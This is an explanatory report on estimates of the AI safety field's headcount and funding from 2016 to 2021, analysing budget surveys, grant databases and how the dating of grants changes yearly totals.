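# Estimates of the size and spending of the AI safety field, 2016 to 2021

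## The field, its funders and the reasons for counting

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The term can also cover problems like biased hiring software and driverless car crashes, but nearly everyone who tried to measure the field between 2016 and 2021 used a narrower definition. It covered existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and disasters of nearly that scale.

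In this field, technical research is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work on making AI systems safe. Governance research deals with policy, strategy and institutions, and some sources call it "strategy" or "non-technical" work. Few people did either full-time. Published headcounts for these years range from a few dozen people to several hundred, and annual spending totals range from about $7 million to about $50 million. The figures vary partly because the field changed from year to year and partly because the estimators counted different things.

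### Organisations and funders

Two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of the field's budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of reasoning in highly capable machines and gave little attention to deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent progress in AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied the long-run prospects of humanity, with AI as one of several topics.

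By 2016 AI Impacts could list more than 50 organisations with an explicit AI safety programme, though together they spent only about $6.6 million. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest research group. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, that year. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had set up as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, had perhaps one. Several of the company researchers had come from the nonprofits and university centres, so some of the companies' hiring moved people within this small field without adding to it.

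There was even less governance research. A team at Yale called Global Politics of AI worked for little or no pay in 2016. Its leader, Allan Dafoe, later built up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was part of FHI from 2018 until it became independent in 2021. In Washington, Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. CSET studies AI mostly as a national security issue, and estimators disagree about whether its staff belong in a count of people working on catastrophic risk.

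Most of the money outside the companies came from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, but *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Open Philanthropy as the field's biggest funder "by far". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, mostly with Musk's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019, mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from many individuals and makes smaller grants, often to a single researcher.

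The funders' relative sizes are easiest to see in 2024, a later year with fuller records. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's spending that year at $63.6 million out of a total of $111.2 million, compared with $13.2 million for SFF, $5 million for FLI and $4 million for LTFF. When one donor supplies more than half of the total, dating that donor's grants differently can change the estimate of the whole field's spending in a given year.

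### The quiet years

The period 2016 to 2021 looks like a lull because it fell between two bursts of publicity. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traces the warnings through the British press and finds that they grew louder in 2015. The second burst began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Timeline of AI safety* starts a new period of the field's history there, marked by open letters calling for a pause in AI development and, a year later, the first government summit on the subject.

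People who worked in the field remember these years as a time of polite indifference. *Diary of a Doomer*, by a machine-learning researcher, describes how the field gained some legitimacy in 2016 from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first workshop on the subject at a leading machine-learning conference. Open mockery became rarer, but a stranger at a conference who learned that the researcher worked on stopping AI from killing everyone would typically say that this was cool and then talk about computer vision. The general public was no more curious. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* uses Google search data to show that, from OpenAI's founding until ChatGPT's release, Americans usually searched for the company less often than for Blockbuster Video, a retailer that had closed in 2014.

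All of this shows that attention to AI risk was low. The period was a trough only if attention had first fallen from a higher level, and no measured series shows a clear fall.

Nerlich's count is the closest to the subject. A search of the Nexis news database for "existential risk" together with AI found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, and the numbers began to rise around 2017, in the middle of the supposed trough. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, measured the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles that contain at least one AI term and at least one word for risk or uncertainty. The share was low before 2016, stood at 0.31% in 2016 and reached 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. The measure is very broad. Words such as "fear" and "crisis" count as risk words, so a story about a market crisis that mentions an AI firm would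 be counted. When Shen matched the recurring topics in these articles to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk, the kind that covers safety failures of AI systems got no weight. The series therefore offers little evidence about extinction in particular, but it is evidence against a general slump in worry about AI.

The earlier peak is also hard to find in the numbers. For The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, two scholars collected every article with the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in three large American newspapers from 1980 to 2023, and excluded those on religion and entertainment. AI was practically absent from the remaining articles through 2015, and it overtook nuclear war only in 2023. If the publicity of 2014 and 2015 had so little effect, attention could not have fallen far afterwards. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception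 of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) does find a steep rise in *New York Times* articles that mention AI, starting in late 2009, but its data end in 2016, when a trough would have begun. Search data might have filled the gap, but people use many variants of the term "AI safety", as *Visual and numerical data in timelines* points out.

The closest thing to a dip is in coverage of AI in general. The number of AI articles in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* peaked in 2018 and then began to fall, but references to risk in those articles became more common over the decade.

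Public interest in AI safety was probably low but slowly rising in these years, rather than in a slump. *Diary of a Doomer*, whose author had twice expected the subject to go mainstream, also says that awareness and concern grew "the whole time". An organisation still open in 2021 had therefore lasted through years of little public interest, but the evidence does not show that it had survived a collapse of interest.

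### Who made the estimates

There were no official statistics on AI safety work, because governments publish research spending by discipline and catastrophic risk from AI is not counted as one. Anyone who wanted to know the field's size or spending had to piece together an estimate from grant databases, organisations' budgets, staff lists and conversations with researchers.

The people who made these estimates came mostly from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The 2017 budget survey first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, and its stated purpose was to show the community how it was setting priorities and where it might have blind spots. 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, made several of the later estimates. Its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* describes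 its figures as extremely rough and offers them as a way to "spot gaps in the current allocation".

The search for gaps rests on the idea of neglectedness, which holds that the fewer resources a problem receives, the stronger the case for adding more. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gives this as the reason for counting, since the value of extra work in an area is "proportional to how neglected it is". A simple model that leads to this rule assumes that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, *N*, so that every doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress. One more person then adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*, so a newcomer to a field of 100 people adds four times as much as a newcomer to a field of 400. It is uncertain whether returns diminish in this way, particularly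 in a young field where researchers can learn from one another, but under the model an error in the headcount leads directly to an error in the career advice.

So the estimators had a reason to prefer low figures. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk in 2022, put his figures of about 300 people and about $50 million a year under the heading "Neglectedness", and compared the money with the billions spent on making AI more capable. A reader asked how there could be only 300 people after the problem had spent most of a decade near the top of EA's agenda. Part of Hilton's answer was that he counted strictly, leaving out people still training for the work and his own time spent writing about it. He also argued that hardly anyone outside EA had cared about the problem, so anyone who started an AI safety organisation was likely to come from EA. That may well be right, but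 it also means that the estimators belonged to the same circle as the people they counted, and could easily miss a university researcher who did relevant work without using the circle's vocabulary.

It would be unfair to conclude that the estimators shaded the numbers on purpose. Hilton gave a 90% interval of around 100 to 1,500 people, meaning he thought there was a 90% chance that the true value was in that range, and he warned that his data might count some people twice. In 80,000 Hours' comparison of causes, people at a 2020 meeting of EA organisations wanted 28% of the movement's money and labour to go to AI, compared with an estimated actual share of 13%. That result suited anyone who wanted more AI safety work, but the biggest proportional gap in the same comparison was in broad efforts such as better institutional decision-making. A low count also makes the field look more neglected,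 and a reader of *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, a later post on Hilton's count, warned that playing up neglectedness was somewhat likely to be counterproductive.

If the motive affected the estimates, it probably did so through the choice of definitions. Someone who believes that a field is tiny and needs recruits will find it natural to count only full-time work aimed directly at existential risk, which is a defensible rule but yields a small number.

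### People, money and three readings of the period

People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their working week on AI safety make one FTE. A headcount from a list of names would count them as two, which is why headcounts tend to be higher than FTE figures for the same staff.

A funding figure for a given year depends on whether it counts spending or commitments. Spending is money used in the year the work takes place. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but the 2017 survey counted none of that money as 2015 spending, because funds take months to pass through a university's administration and the researchers mostly began work in 2016. A commitment is the full value of a grant, recorded in the year of the award. A $3 million grant awarded in 2017 for three years of work is a $3 million commitment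 in 2017, but about $1 million of spending in each of the three years. Open Philanthropy's grants often last three years or longer, so 80,000 Hours averaged the funder's awards over 2017 to 2019 to get an annual figure.

Spending is a poor measure of capacity, even when it is dated correctly. AI Impacts estimates that a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI costs roughly ten times as much afterwards. Measured spending jumps, but the researcher still counts as one FTE. The test of what happened between 2016 and 2021 therefore has to rest mainly on the number of people, with spending as supporting evidence.

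On that test, growth means more FTE under an unchanged definition. The definition must stay the same because estimators revise their methods. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised his figure from 300 to 400 FTE, explaining that this reflected a better estimate and no notable change in the number of researchers. A graph of the two figures would appear to show the field growing by a third within months.

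Steadiness means about the same FTE at the end of the period as at the start, whatever happened to budgets. Survival means that organisations stayed open without adding capacity. Establishing survival in this sense requires staff figures for the same organisation in different years. A list of organisations that existed in both 2016 and 2021 is not enough, because it would include a centre that tripled its staff as well as one that hired nobody.

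## Spending from 2014 to 2017, estimated from organisations' budgets

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for AI safety at "well under $10 million a year", without a breakdown. Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project published the first detailed figures in February 2017, in a budget survey that AI Impacts republished that month. He recorded each organisation's budget for each year from 2014 to 2017 and added them up.

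### Which projects and which money

Farquhar included a project if the people running it described it as AI safety work, or if others in the field pointed it out to him as such. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science on topics like verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires) when the researchers were doing it for reasons other than AI safety. His database has 45 entries, one per programme. He writes of "more than 50 organisations", but several organisations have more than one entry and the true number is closer to 30.

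About three-quarters of the entries in Farquhar's database are 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so FLI in effect did much of the selecting. The database includes a Carnegie Mellon project on verifying AI-controlled physical systems, at $70,000 for 2016, because FLI paid for it. Farquhar would probably have left out the same project if an ordinary government grant had funded it. But he did leave out some of the grants listed in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, including Heather Roff's study of human control over weapons, Peter Asaro's work on legal liability and Moshe Vardi's project on the future of work. Andrew Critch used the same database in *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, but thought its definition was much more liberal than his own.

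For an organisation that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar counted a share of its budget based on how its projects were divided. This matters most for FHI, which accounts for $0.80 million of his $1.75 million total for 2014. The FHI figure came from a conversation, so nobody can check the share directly. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives budgets of about $1 million each for FHI and MIRI, which suggests that Farquhar counted around four-fifths of FHI's budget. The MIRI budget is also consistent with his figure of $0.95 million.

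Regranted money also risked being counted twice. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI, which set aside $1.5 million of it for the Strategic AI Research Centre, an Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom. Farquhar counted that money once, at the centre that did the work. He warned that he might not have caught every such case, and he did miss one. *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) explains that FLI grants would pay for about $100,000 of MIRI's 2016 budget, but the database lists both MIRI's full budget and a separate $90,000 for its FLI grant. The error is only about 1% of the year's total.

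### The totals

Farquhar's figures, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
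| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | undecided |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Growth on the year before | | 87% | 100% | 39% |

Farquhar's published table swaps the ethics and outreach rows, so it appears to show a sudden $1 million for outreach in 2017. The individual entries show that the money was for ethics. Nearly all of it comes from two guesses of $0.5 million each, one for a new programme at Carnegie Mellon and one for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

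Spending rose by $1.53 million in 2015, of which MIRI and the companies accounted for $0.70 million each. In 2016 the biggest addition was $1.22 million of technical research in universities, almost all funded by FLI grants, followed by $0.90 million at companies.

Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew more slowly in 2016, "at about 20%", but in his own figures they rose 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. He may have had 2015 in mind, when the rise was 16%, or an earlier draft of the data. Strategy spending did grow more slowly than technical spending, which nearly doubled in 2016, but the gap was smaller than he suggests. Almost all the growth in strategy spending came from FLI money. FHI's own strategy budget fell from $0.80 million to $0.70 million, while the Strategic AI Research Centre's budget grew by $0.37 million and seven small FLI grants added $0.28 million.

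### $9 million or $10.5 million for 2017

A version of the survey dated 1 February and the one that AI Impacts posted on 20 February both give the 2017 forecast as $10.5 million in a heading, but the table adds up to $9.09 million. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Its 2017 budget was not public, so Farquhar left it out of the table but assumed $1 million for it in his pie charts. Adding that amount brings the total to $10.09 million. The published versions do not explain the remaining $0.4 million.

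Other sources repeated the lower figure. Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours gives $9 million in the text and "$10m of annual funding" in the summary table. Critch gives about $9 million, split into $5 million for 24 technical projects and $4 million for 20 related ones. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes the exact figure of $9.09 million but dates it to 2018, so its readers could mistake a forecast made in early 2017 for a count made a year later.

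$9.09 million is also the better 2017 figure to compare with 2016. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but Farquhar counted none of this for 2015 and, for 2016, only the $40,000 covered by an FLI grant. The 60% growth from $6.56 million in 2016 to $10.5 million in 2017 therefore comes partly from counting CFAR's whole budget only in 2017. Leaving its general budget out of both years gives growth of 39%.

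Even the 39% growth figure depends on guesses about a few organisations. FLI's grants were due to shrink slightly in 2017, so all of the growth had to come from other organisations. Farquhar allowed $0.5 million each for three centres that had barely begun, the two ethics programmes and CHAI at Berkeley, and added $0.6 million for FHI and $0.5 million for DeepMind. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not asked the new centres how fast they expected to hire. He also left out two possible sources of growth, a centre that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning and FLI's next round of grants. The forecast was close for MIRI, the one organisation that can be checked. Farquhar estimated $2.0 million, and MIRI (2017) put its budget for the year at roughly $1.9 million.

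### Spreading the grants over years

FLI announced its grants in the summer of 2015 and planned to pay them for up to three years. To count the money in the years when the work took place, Farquhar assumed that each team spent none of its grant in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. For example, a $180,000 grant to Wendell Wallach at Yale appears as about $67,000 in 2016 and $56,000 in 2017. The Strategic AI Research Centre is an exception, with $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.5 million in each of the next two years.

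The doubling in 2016 depends on this schedule. The 33 grants that follow it contribute $1.79 million to the 2016 total, which implies a full value of about $4.8 million ($1.79 million ÷ 0.37). Assigning that sum to different years would test how much the schedule matters. The Future of Life Institute expected most projects to start by September 2015, so one reasonable alternative is to spread the money evenly over 36 months from that date. Another is to record it all in the year of the award, as a list of commitments would.

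| Dating of the FLI grants | 2015 ($m) | 2016 ($m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's schedule | 3.3 | 6.6 | +100% |
| Evenly over 36 months from September 2015 | 3.8 | 6.4 | +67% |
| Full value in the year of award | 8.1 | 4.8 | −41% |

The same grants and researchers can imply that the field doubled in 2016 or shrank by two-fifths, depending on how the grants are divided between years. Farquhar's choice is much closer to the truth than the last row, because three years of work could not all have been done in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) also supports his choice. According to the report, FLI spent $2.6 million that year, 84% of it (about $2.2 million) on AI research projects, and most of the payments were first instalments. Farquhar's entries for FLI-funded work in 2016, including the Strategic AI Research Centre, total $2.3 million. The two figures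 measure slightly different things, since a university can receive money months before anyone spends it, but they are close enough to rule out a large error in the 2016 total. The 2015 figure is less certain, because Farquhar's schedule includes no spending on this work that year, and a team that started on time in September would have spent something before the end of the year.

### Company researchers at $300,000 each

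No company published a budget for AI safety. Farquhar talked to some of the researchers and to people outside the companies, estimated how much of each researcher's time went on safety, and multiplied by $300,000 a year, a round figure meant to cover salary, overheads and computing. The company row of the table is therefore a headcount converted into dollars. Dividing by $300,000 turns it back into people:

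- DeepMind: $1.0 million, or 3.3 FTE
- OpenAI: $0.45 million, or 1.5 FTE
- Google Brain, Google's other deep-learning group: $0.15 million, or 0.5 FTE

This settles an ambiguity in the survey, where Farquhar writes that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". The range is for each laboratory separately, with Google Brain at 0.5 and OpenAI at 1.5, so together they had about two FTEs. The OpenAI figure was a guess, made up of one full-time researcher and half of another.

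Raising the conversion rate by $100,000 per researcher would add about $0.5 million to the 2016 total without adding a person, and later estimators put the cost of company teams considerably higher. Using this rate also makes the total rise when people only change employer, as several key researchers had.

MIRI planned to spend $700,000 on wages and benefits for its existing researchers in 2016. This covered about six fellows and some contractors, so a fellow cost roughly $100,000. If a fellow left for OpenAI, MIRI's budget would fall by $100,000 and OpenAI's entry would rise by $300,000, so measured spending would rise by $200,000 with no change in the number of researchers. The tenfold increase in Farquhar's illustration would require a researcher who had been living on $30,000, which sounds more like a student on a small grant than a MIRI fellow.

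This effect is real but cannot explain the doubling in 2016. Company spending rose by $0.9 million, equal to three researchers. If all three had come from nonprofits at $100,000 each, $0.6 million of the increase would have been due to the higher cost per researcher, which is less than a fifth of the year's growth in total spending.

DeepMind's 2016 entry of $1.0 million has a bigger problem. Farquhar based it on one established researcher and three new hires, and it includes more than three full salaries for the year, although he notes that most of the new people arrived right at the end of 2016. The entry therefore reflects the size of the team in December rather than spending over the year, which Farquhar had set out to measure. DeepMind probably spent closer to the $0.4 million he gives for 2015. With that correction, the 2016 total falls to about $6.0 million and growth for the year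 falls to 82%.

### People at the end of 2016

The survey counts people only at the larger technical groups. It lists seven research fellows at MIRI, three to four full-time equivalents at DeepMind, and two people at OpenAI and Google Brain combined, which add up to 12 to 13 people.

Farquhar's count of seven at MIRI may include an assistant research fellow. In its September appeal to donors, MIRI (2016) counted seven technical research staff: six research fellows and one assistant research fellow. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), a research fellow there holds a full-time permanent position, and the assistant, Ryan Carey, joined in September. Two more researchers had agreed to start in the following months, so there may instead have been a seventh research fellow by December. Neither count includes MIRI's six research associates and interns, or its director, who did some technical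 work while running the organisation.

These 12 or 13 people account for $3.35 million, about half of the spending in 2016. There is no sound way to estimate how many researchers the other half paid for. About $1.2 million of it went to FHI and the Strategic AI Research Centre, for which Farquhar gives no staff figures. About $1.4 million more went to university projects that each had less than $100,000 for the year, which might pay for a doctoral student or for a few months of a professor's time on a subject they would have studied anyway. A budget survey also barely registers largely unpaid groups such as Dafoe's at Yale, whose entry is only $20,000 and is marked as a guess.

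### How far to trust the estimate

The method works best for organisations with a public budget and a single purpose. MIRI has both, and the database uses MIRI's own figures of $950,000 for 2014, $1.65 million for 2015 and $1.75 million for 2016. Five of the 45 estimates (MIRI, DeepMind, FHI, the Strategic AI Research Centre and OpenAI) make up two-thirds of the 2016 total, so an error in one of the small grants hardly changes it.

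Errors in the larger entries partly cancel out. DeepMind's entry is probably too high by around $0.6 million, while the entry for the Future of Life Institute's own work is too low. Farquhar lists $80,000 for the institute's outreach and conferences in 2016, but it spent about $340,000 on them, though some of the outreach concerned nuclear weapons. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has no entry, although Wiblin names it among the most significant organisations in the field. A figure between $6 million and $7 million seems fair for 2016 spending by people who called their work AI safety. This excludes university research that might help with the same problems under another name, and anyone who thinks much of that research is relevant will find the total far too small.

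The 2014 total is the least reliable in the series. It includes only two organisations, and every other entry is zero. Some of the zeros may be correct, but the survey was made in early 2017 and started from the programmes that existed then, so it could easily have missed projects that had already closed. The nearly fourfold growth from 2014 to 2016 is therefore probably somewhat overstated, though the survey would have to have missed a great deal of work for there to have been no growth at all.

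### The cliff expected in 2018

Farquhar also warned that the academic grants supporting both the FLI grantees and FHI were due to end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff". He did not say how large the drop would be, but his survey data allow a rough estimate. FLI's 2015 grants, including the one for the Strategic AI Research Centre, supply about $2.0 million of the 2017 forecast, or 22%. If the 32% marked "later" was all for 2018, they would still supply around $1.9 million that year and then end.

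The risk was mainly to universities, where these FLI grants made up about two-thirds of the technical spending forecast for 2017. MIRI expected only a final $80,000 from FLI that year, out of a budget of about $2 million, so the end of its grant would have little effect. Small university projects didn't have other funding to fall back on, and their researchers might return to whatever work their departments would fund.

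Farquhar did not treat the funding cliff as certain. FLI had just announced a second round of grants, and the MIT Media Lab had announced a $27 million centre, though its plans were still vague. He also advised donors not to pass up good opportunities in order to save money for 2018, because other funders might appear by then. One such funder was Open Philanthropy, which had made AI safety a focus area in 2016. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy's giving in the area increased considerably from around that time.

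## Spending from 2016 to 2021, estimated from grants

Open Philanthropy lists its grants in a public database. Once it had become the main funder, estimators could add up its AI grants instead of surveying the field programme by programme, as Farquhar had. Their totals are far higher than his. The grant databases give $43.2 million for 2017, including a single grant of $30 million, compared with his forecast of $9.09 million.

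### Building a total from grant databases

Stephen McAleese published the fullest series of this kind in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 with each funder's figures for 2024. For the years up to 2021, the main funders it includes are Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF. It leaves out company research, government grants to universities and most individual donations.

Next he had to decide which grants were for AI safety. Open Philanthropy sorts its grants into focus areas, including risks from advanced AI, but the labels in its downloadable file are unreliable. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from July 2022, found 107 AI grants on the website but only three with that label in the file. Tyler Maule, who compiled *Historical EA funding data* the same year, thought this was because AI risk is a subcategory of longtermism (work meant to benefit the far future) and the file keeps only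 one label per grant. For example, a grant of more than $13 million from March 2022 appears in the file only as "Longtermism". Maule had to correct a reader who relied on the labels and calculated that Open Philanthropy had given just $1.8 million to AI in the first eight months of 2022, about a tenth of what the new FTX Future Fund had given.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no AI safety label in its records. They list each grant's round, source of money, organisation, amount, receiving charity and purpose, which is usually "General support". Recent rounds include grants for a conference on category theory and a foundation for research on ageing, as well as for AI safety groups. An estimator has to know or look up what each recipient does, and two careful people will classify some grants differently.

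About half of LTFF's money comes from Open Philanthropy, so adding up both funders' grants would count some dollars twice. To avoid this, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF and kept the grants that LTFF made with the money.

The last step, adding up the grants by year, is where the method differs most from Farquhar's. The databases list each grant's full value on the date of the award, so the yearly totals measure commitments, while Farquhar tried to measure spending. The commitments can also change later. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a grant to CHAI of $11,955,246 over five years and notes that the amount changed in April 2024, so copies of the list downloaded before then give a slightly different total for 2021.

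### The yearly totals

In 2023, one of McAleese's readers reproduced the annual totals behind his chart. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Year | Total awarded | Change on the year before | Large multi-year grants in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.6 | +453% | |
| 2017 | 43.2 | +558% | OpenAI, 30 |
| 2018 | 4.3 | −90% | |
| 2019 | 63.8 | +1,391% | CSET, 55 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | −69% | |
| 2021 | 90.8 | +362% | CSET, 38.9; CHAI, about 12 |

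The totals rise fifteenfold in one year and fall by two-thirds in the next because of a handful of awards, not because the field changed that much in size. The 2016 total is almost identical to Farquhar's $6.56 million by coincidence. His figure is for work that MIRI, FHI, the companies and the FLI grantees did in 2016, while the $6.6 million here is what Open Philanthropy awarded that year for work then and later. The two figures overlap little.

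McAleese's running totals for each funder can be used to roughly divide the period's spending between them. He puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million up to the end of 2023, including about $46 million in 2023 and $73 million in 2022. Subtracting those two years and $1.2 million from 2015 leaves about $216 million for 2016 to 2021. The same subtraction gives SFF between $10 million and $16 million, depending on the version of his overview, all of it from 2019 onwards. LTFF comes to less than $3 million. Together the three total between $227 million and $235 million, close to the $228 million in the table. More than 90% came from Open Philanthropy, so the series mostly reflects that foundation's decisions.

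Other tallies of the same databases are not directly comparable. Maule sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into a few broad causes by his own judgement, and his totals combine AI with pandemics and other catastrophic risks. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update by another author, converts all amounts to 2025 dollars, which makes spending in the early years look larger. It also includes grants for causes such as criminal justice reform, which Maule left out of his summary. The two also remove double counting differently. Maule excluded money that GiveWell had directed on Open Philanthropy's behalf, but according to the update he excluded too much, because some of those grants had several donors.

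Any tally is also incomplete for recent years, because funders publish grants months after awarding them. When Maule made his estimate for 2022, Open Philanthropy's list seemed to run only to about June. The 2025 update at first found that EA funding had been falling since 2022, but its author withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing data. The delay is now a small problem for 2016 to 2021, but a tally of 2021 spending made in early 2022 would have been too low.

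### The OpenAI and CSET grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with one other member. Farquhar had estimated that OpenAI's safety team cost only $0.45 million in 2016, so even a team several times larger would not have used $10 million a year. Much of the grant is better understood as payment for a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and counting all of it as AI safety spending seems hard to defend.

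Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. It said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. In August 2021 it added $38.92 million over three years. It is unclear whether CSET's research on AI and national security should count as AI safety spending.

The databases date the founding grant to January 2019, but Open Philanthropy mentions in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it had already included the grant in its review of 2018. Dating the grant to 2018 would raise that year's total from $4.3 million to $59.3 million, moving it from the field's lowest to one of its highest, and would cut the 2019 total to $8.8 million.

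The OpenAI grant and the two CSET grants add up to $123.9 million, or 54% of the series total from 2016 to 2021. The next table shows how much the estimates change when each of these grants is counted in full in the year of its award, spread over its term in equal yearly parts starting with that year, or left out. The last row also spreads all the remaining grants over three years.

| $ million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
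|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value in the year of award | 6.6 | 43.2 | 4.3 | 63.8 | 19.6 | 90.8 |
| Three large grants spread over their terms | 6.6 | 23.2 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 30.6 | 75.8 |
| Three large grants left out | 6.6 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Three large grants left out, the rest spread over three years | 2.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 26.8 |

The 2019 figure in the second row consists of $10 million for the last year of the OpenAI grant, $11 million for the first year of CSET and $8.8 million of other awards. In 2020, funding fell by 69% in the first row, rose by 3% in the second and more than doubled in the third.

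The second row is the closest of the four to actual spending on everything the funders called AI risk, but it is too high for 2021. It includes at least $27 million for CSET that year, because the new grants overlap with the founding one. CSET announced its third round as $42 million, a little more than Open Philanthropy's figure, and expected the money to last through 2025. It put its total funding since 2019 at over $100 million, which is a little more than $14 million a year over seven years. The second row also counts the full five-year value of the CHAI grant in 2021. Correcting both brings the 2021 figure down to little more than $50 million.

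The last row assumes the smaller grants lasted three years, which is a reasonable guess for Open Philanthropy's grants but too long for many of LTFF's small ones. If most of the smaller grants lasted only one year, the third row would be more accurate.

McAleese dealt with the swings by drawing a smoothed line through his chart, using an exponential moving average. Each year's smoothed value *S* combines that year's awards *x* with the previous smoothed value:

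*S*(this year) = *a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *S*(last year)

After a reader found that the weights in McAleese's spreadsheet favoured the past over the current year, McAleese raised the current year's weight, *a*, from 0.33 to 0.4, which corresponds to averaging over about four years. Starting from zero in 2014, the new weight gives $33.4 million for 2019, $27.9 million for 2020 and $53.0 million for 2021. The smoothed line is easier to read than the raw totals, but the formula ignores how long a grant lasts. It places 40% of CSET's five-year founding grant in the first year, compared with 20% if the grant were divided evenly.

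Grant sizes are skewed across the whole list, and the large grants are the extreme case. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant is about $257,000 and the mean is $1.67 million. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* tested the sizes and found that they fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. With that median and mean, about one grant in six would be at least seven times the median. A year's total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes one or two of the rare, very large grants.

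### The figures of $40 million for 2019 and $50 million for 2020

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that EA donors gave $40 million for AI risk in 2019. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, made minor adjustments and added a share of other donors' money. He guessed that these other donors gave $30 million a year to all long-term and movement-building causes combined, based on a rough tally of the medium-sized donors he knew about.

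Todd does not list the grants in his average, but it very probably includes those to CSET and OpenAI. The awards above for 2017, 2018 and 2019 total $111.3 million, or $37.1 million a year, which leaves only about $3 million of his $40 million for anyone else. Without the CSET grant, the awards would average $18.8 million a year, and he would have needed to assign about $21 million of the guessed $30 million to AI alone to reach $40 million. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he also mentions OpenAI as one reason Open Philanthropy's total for 2017 was unusually high.

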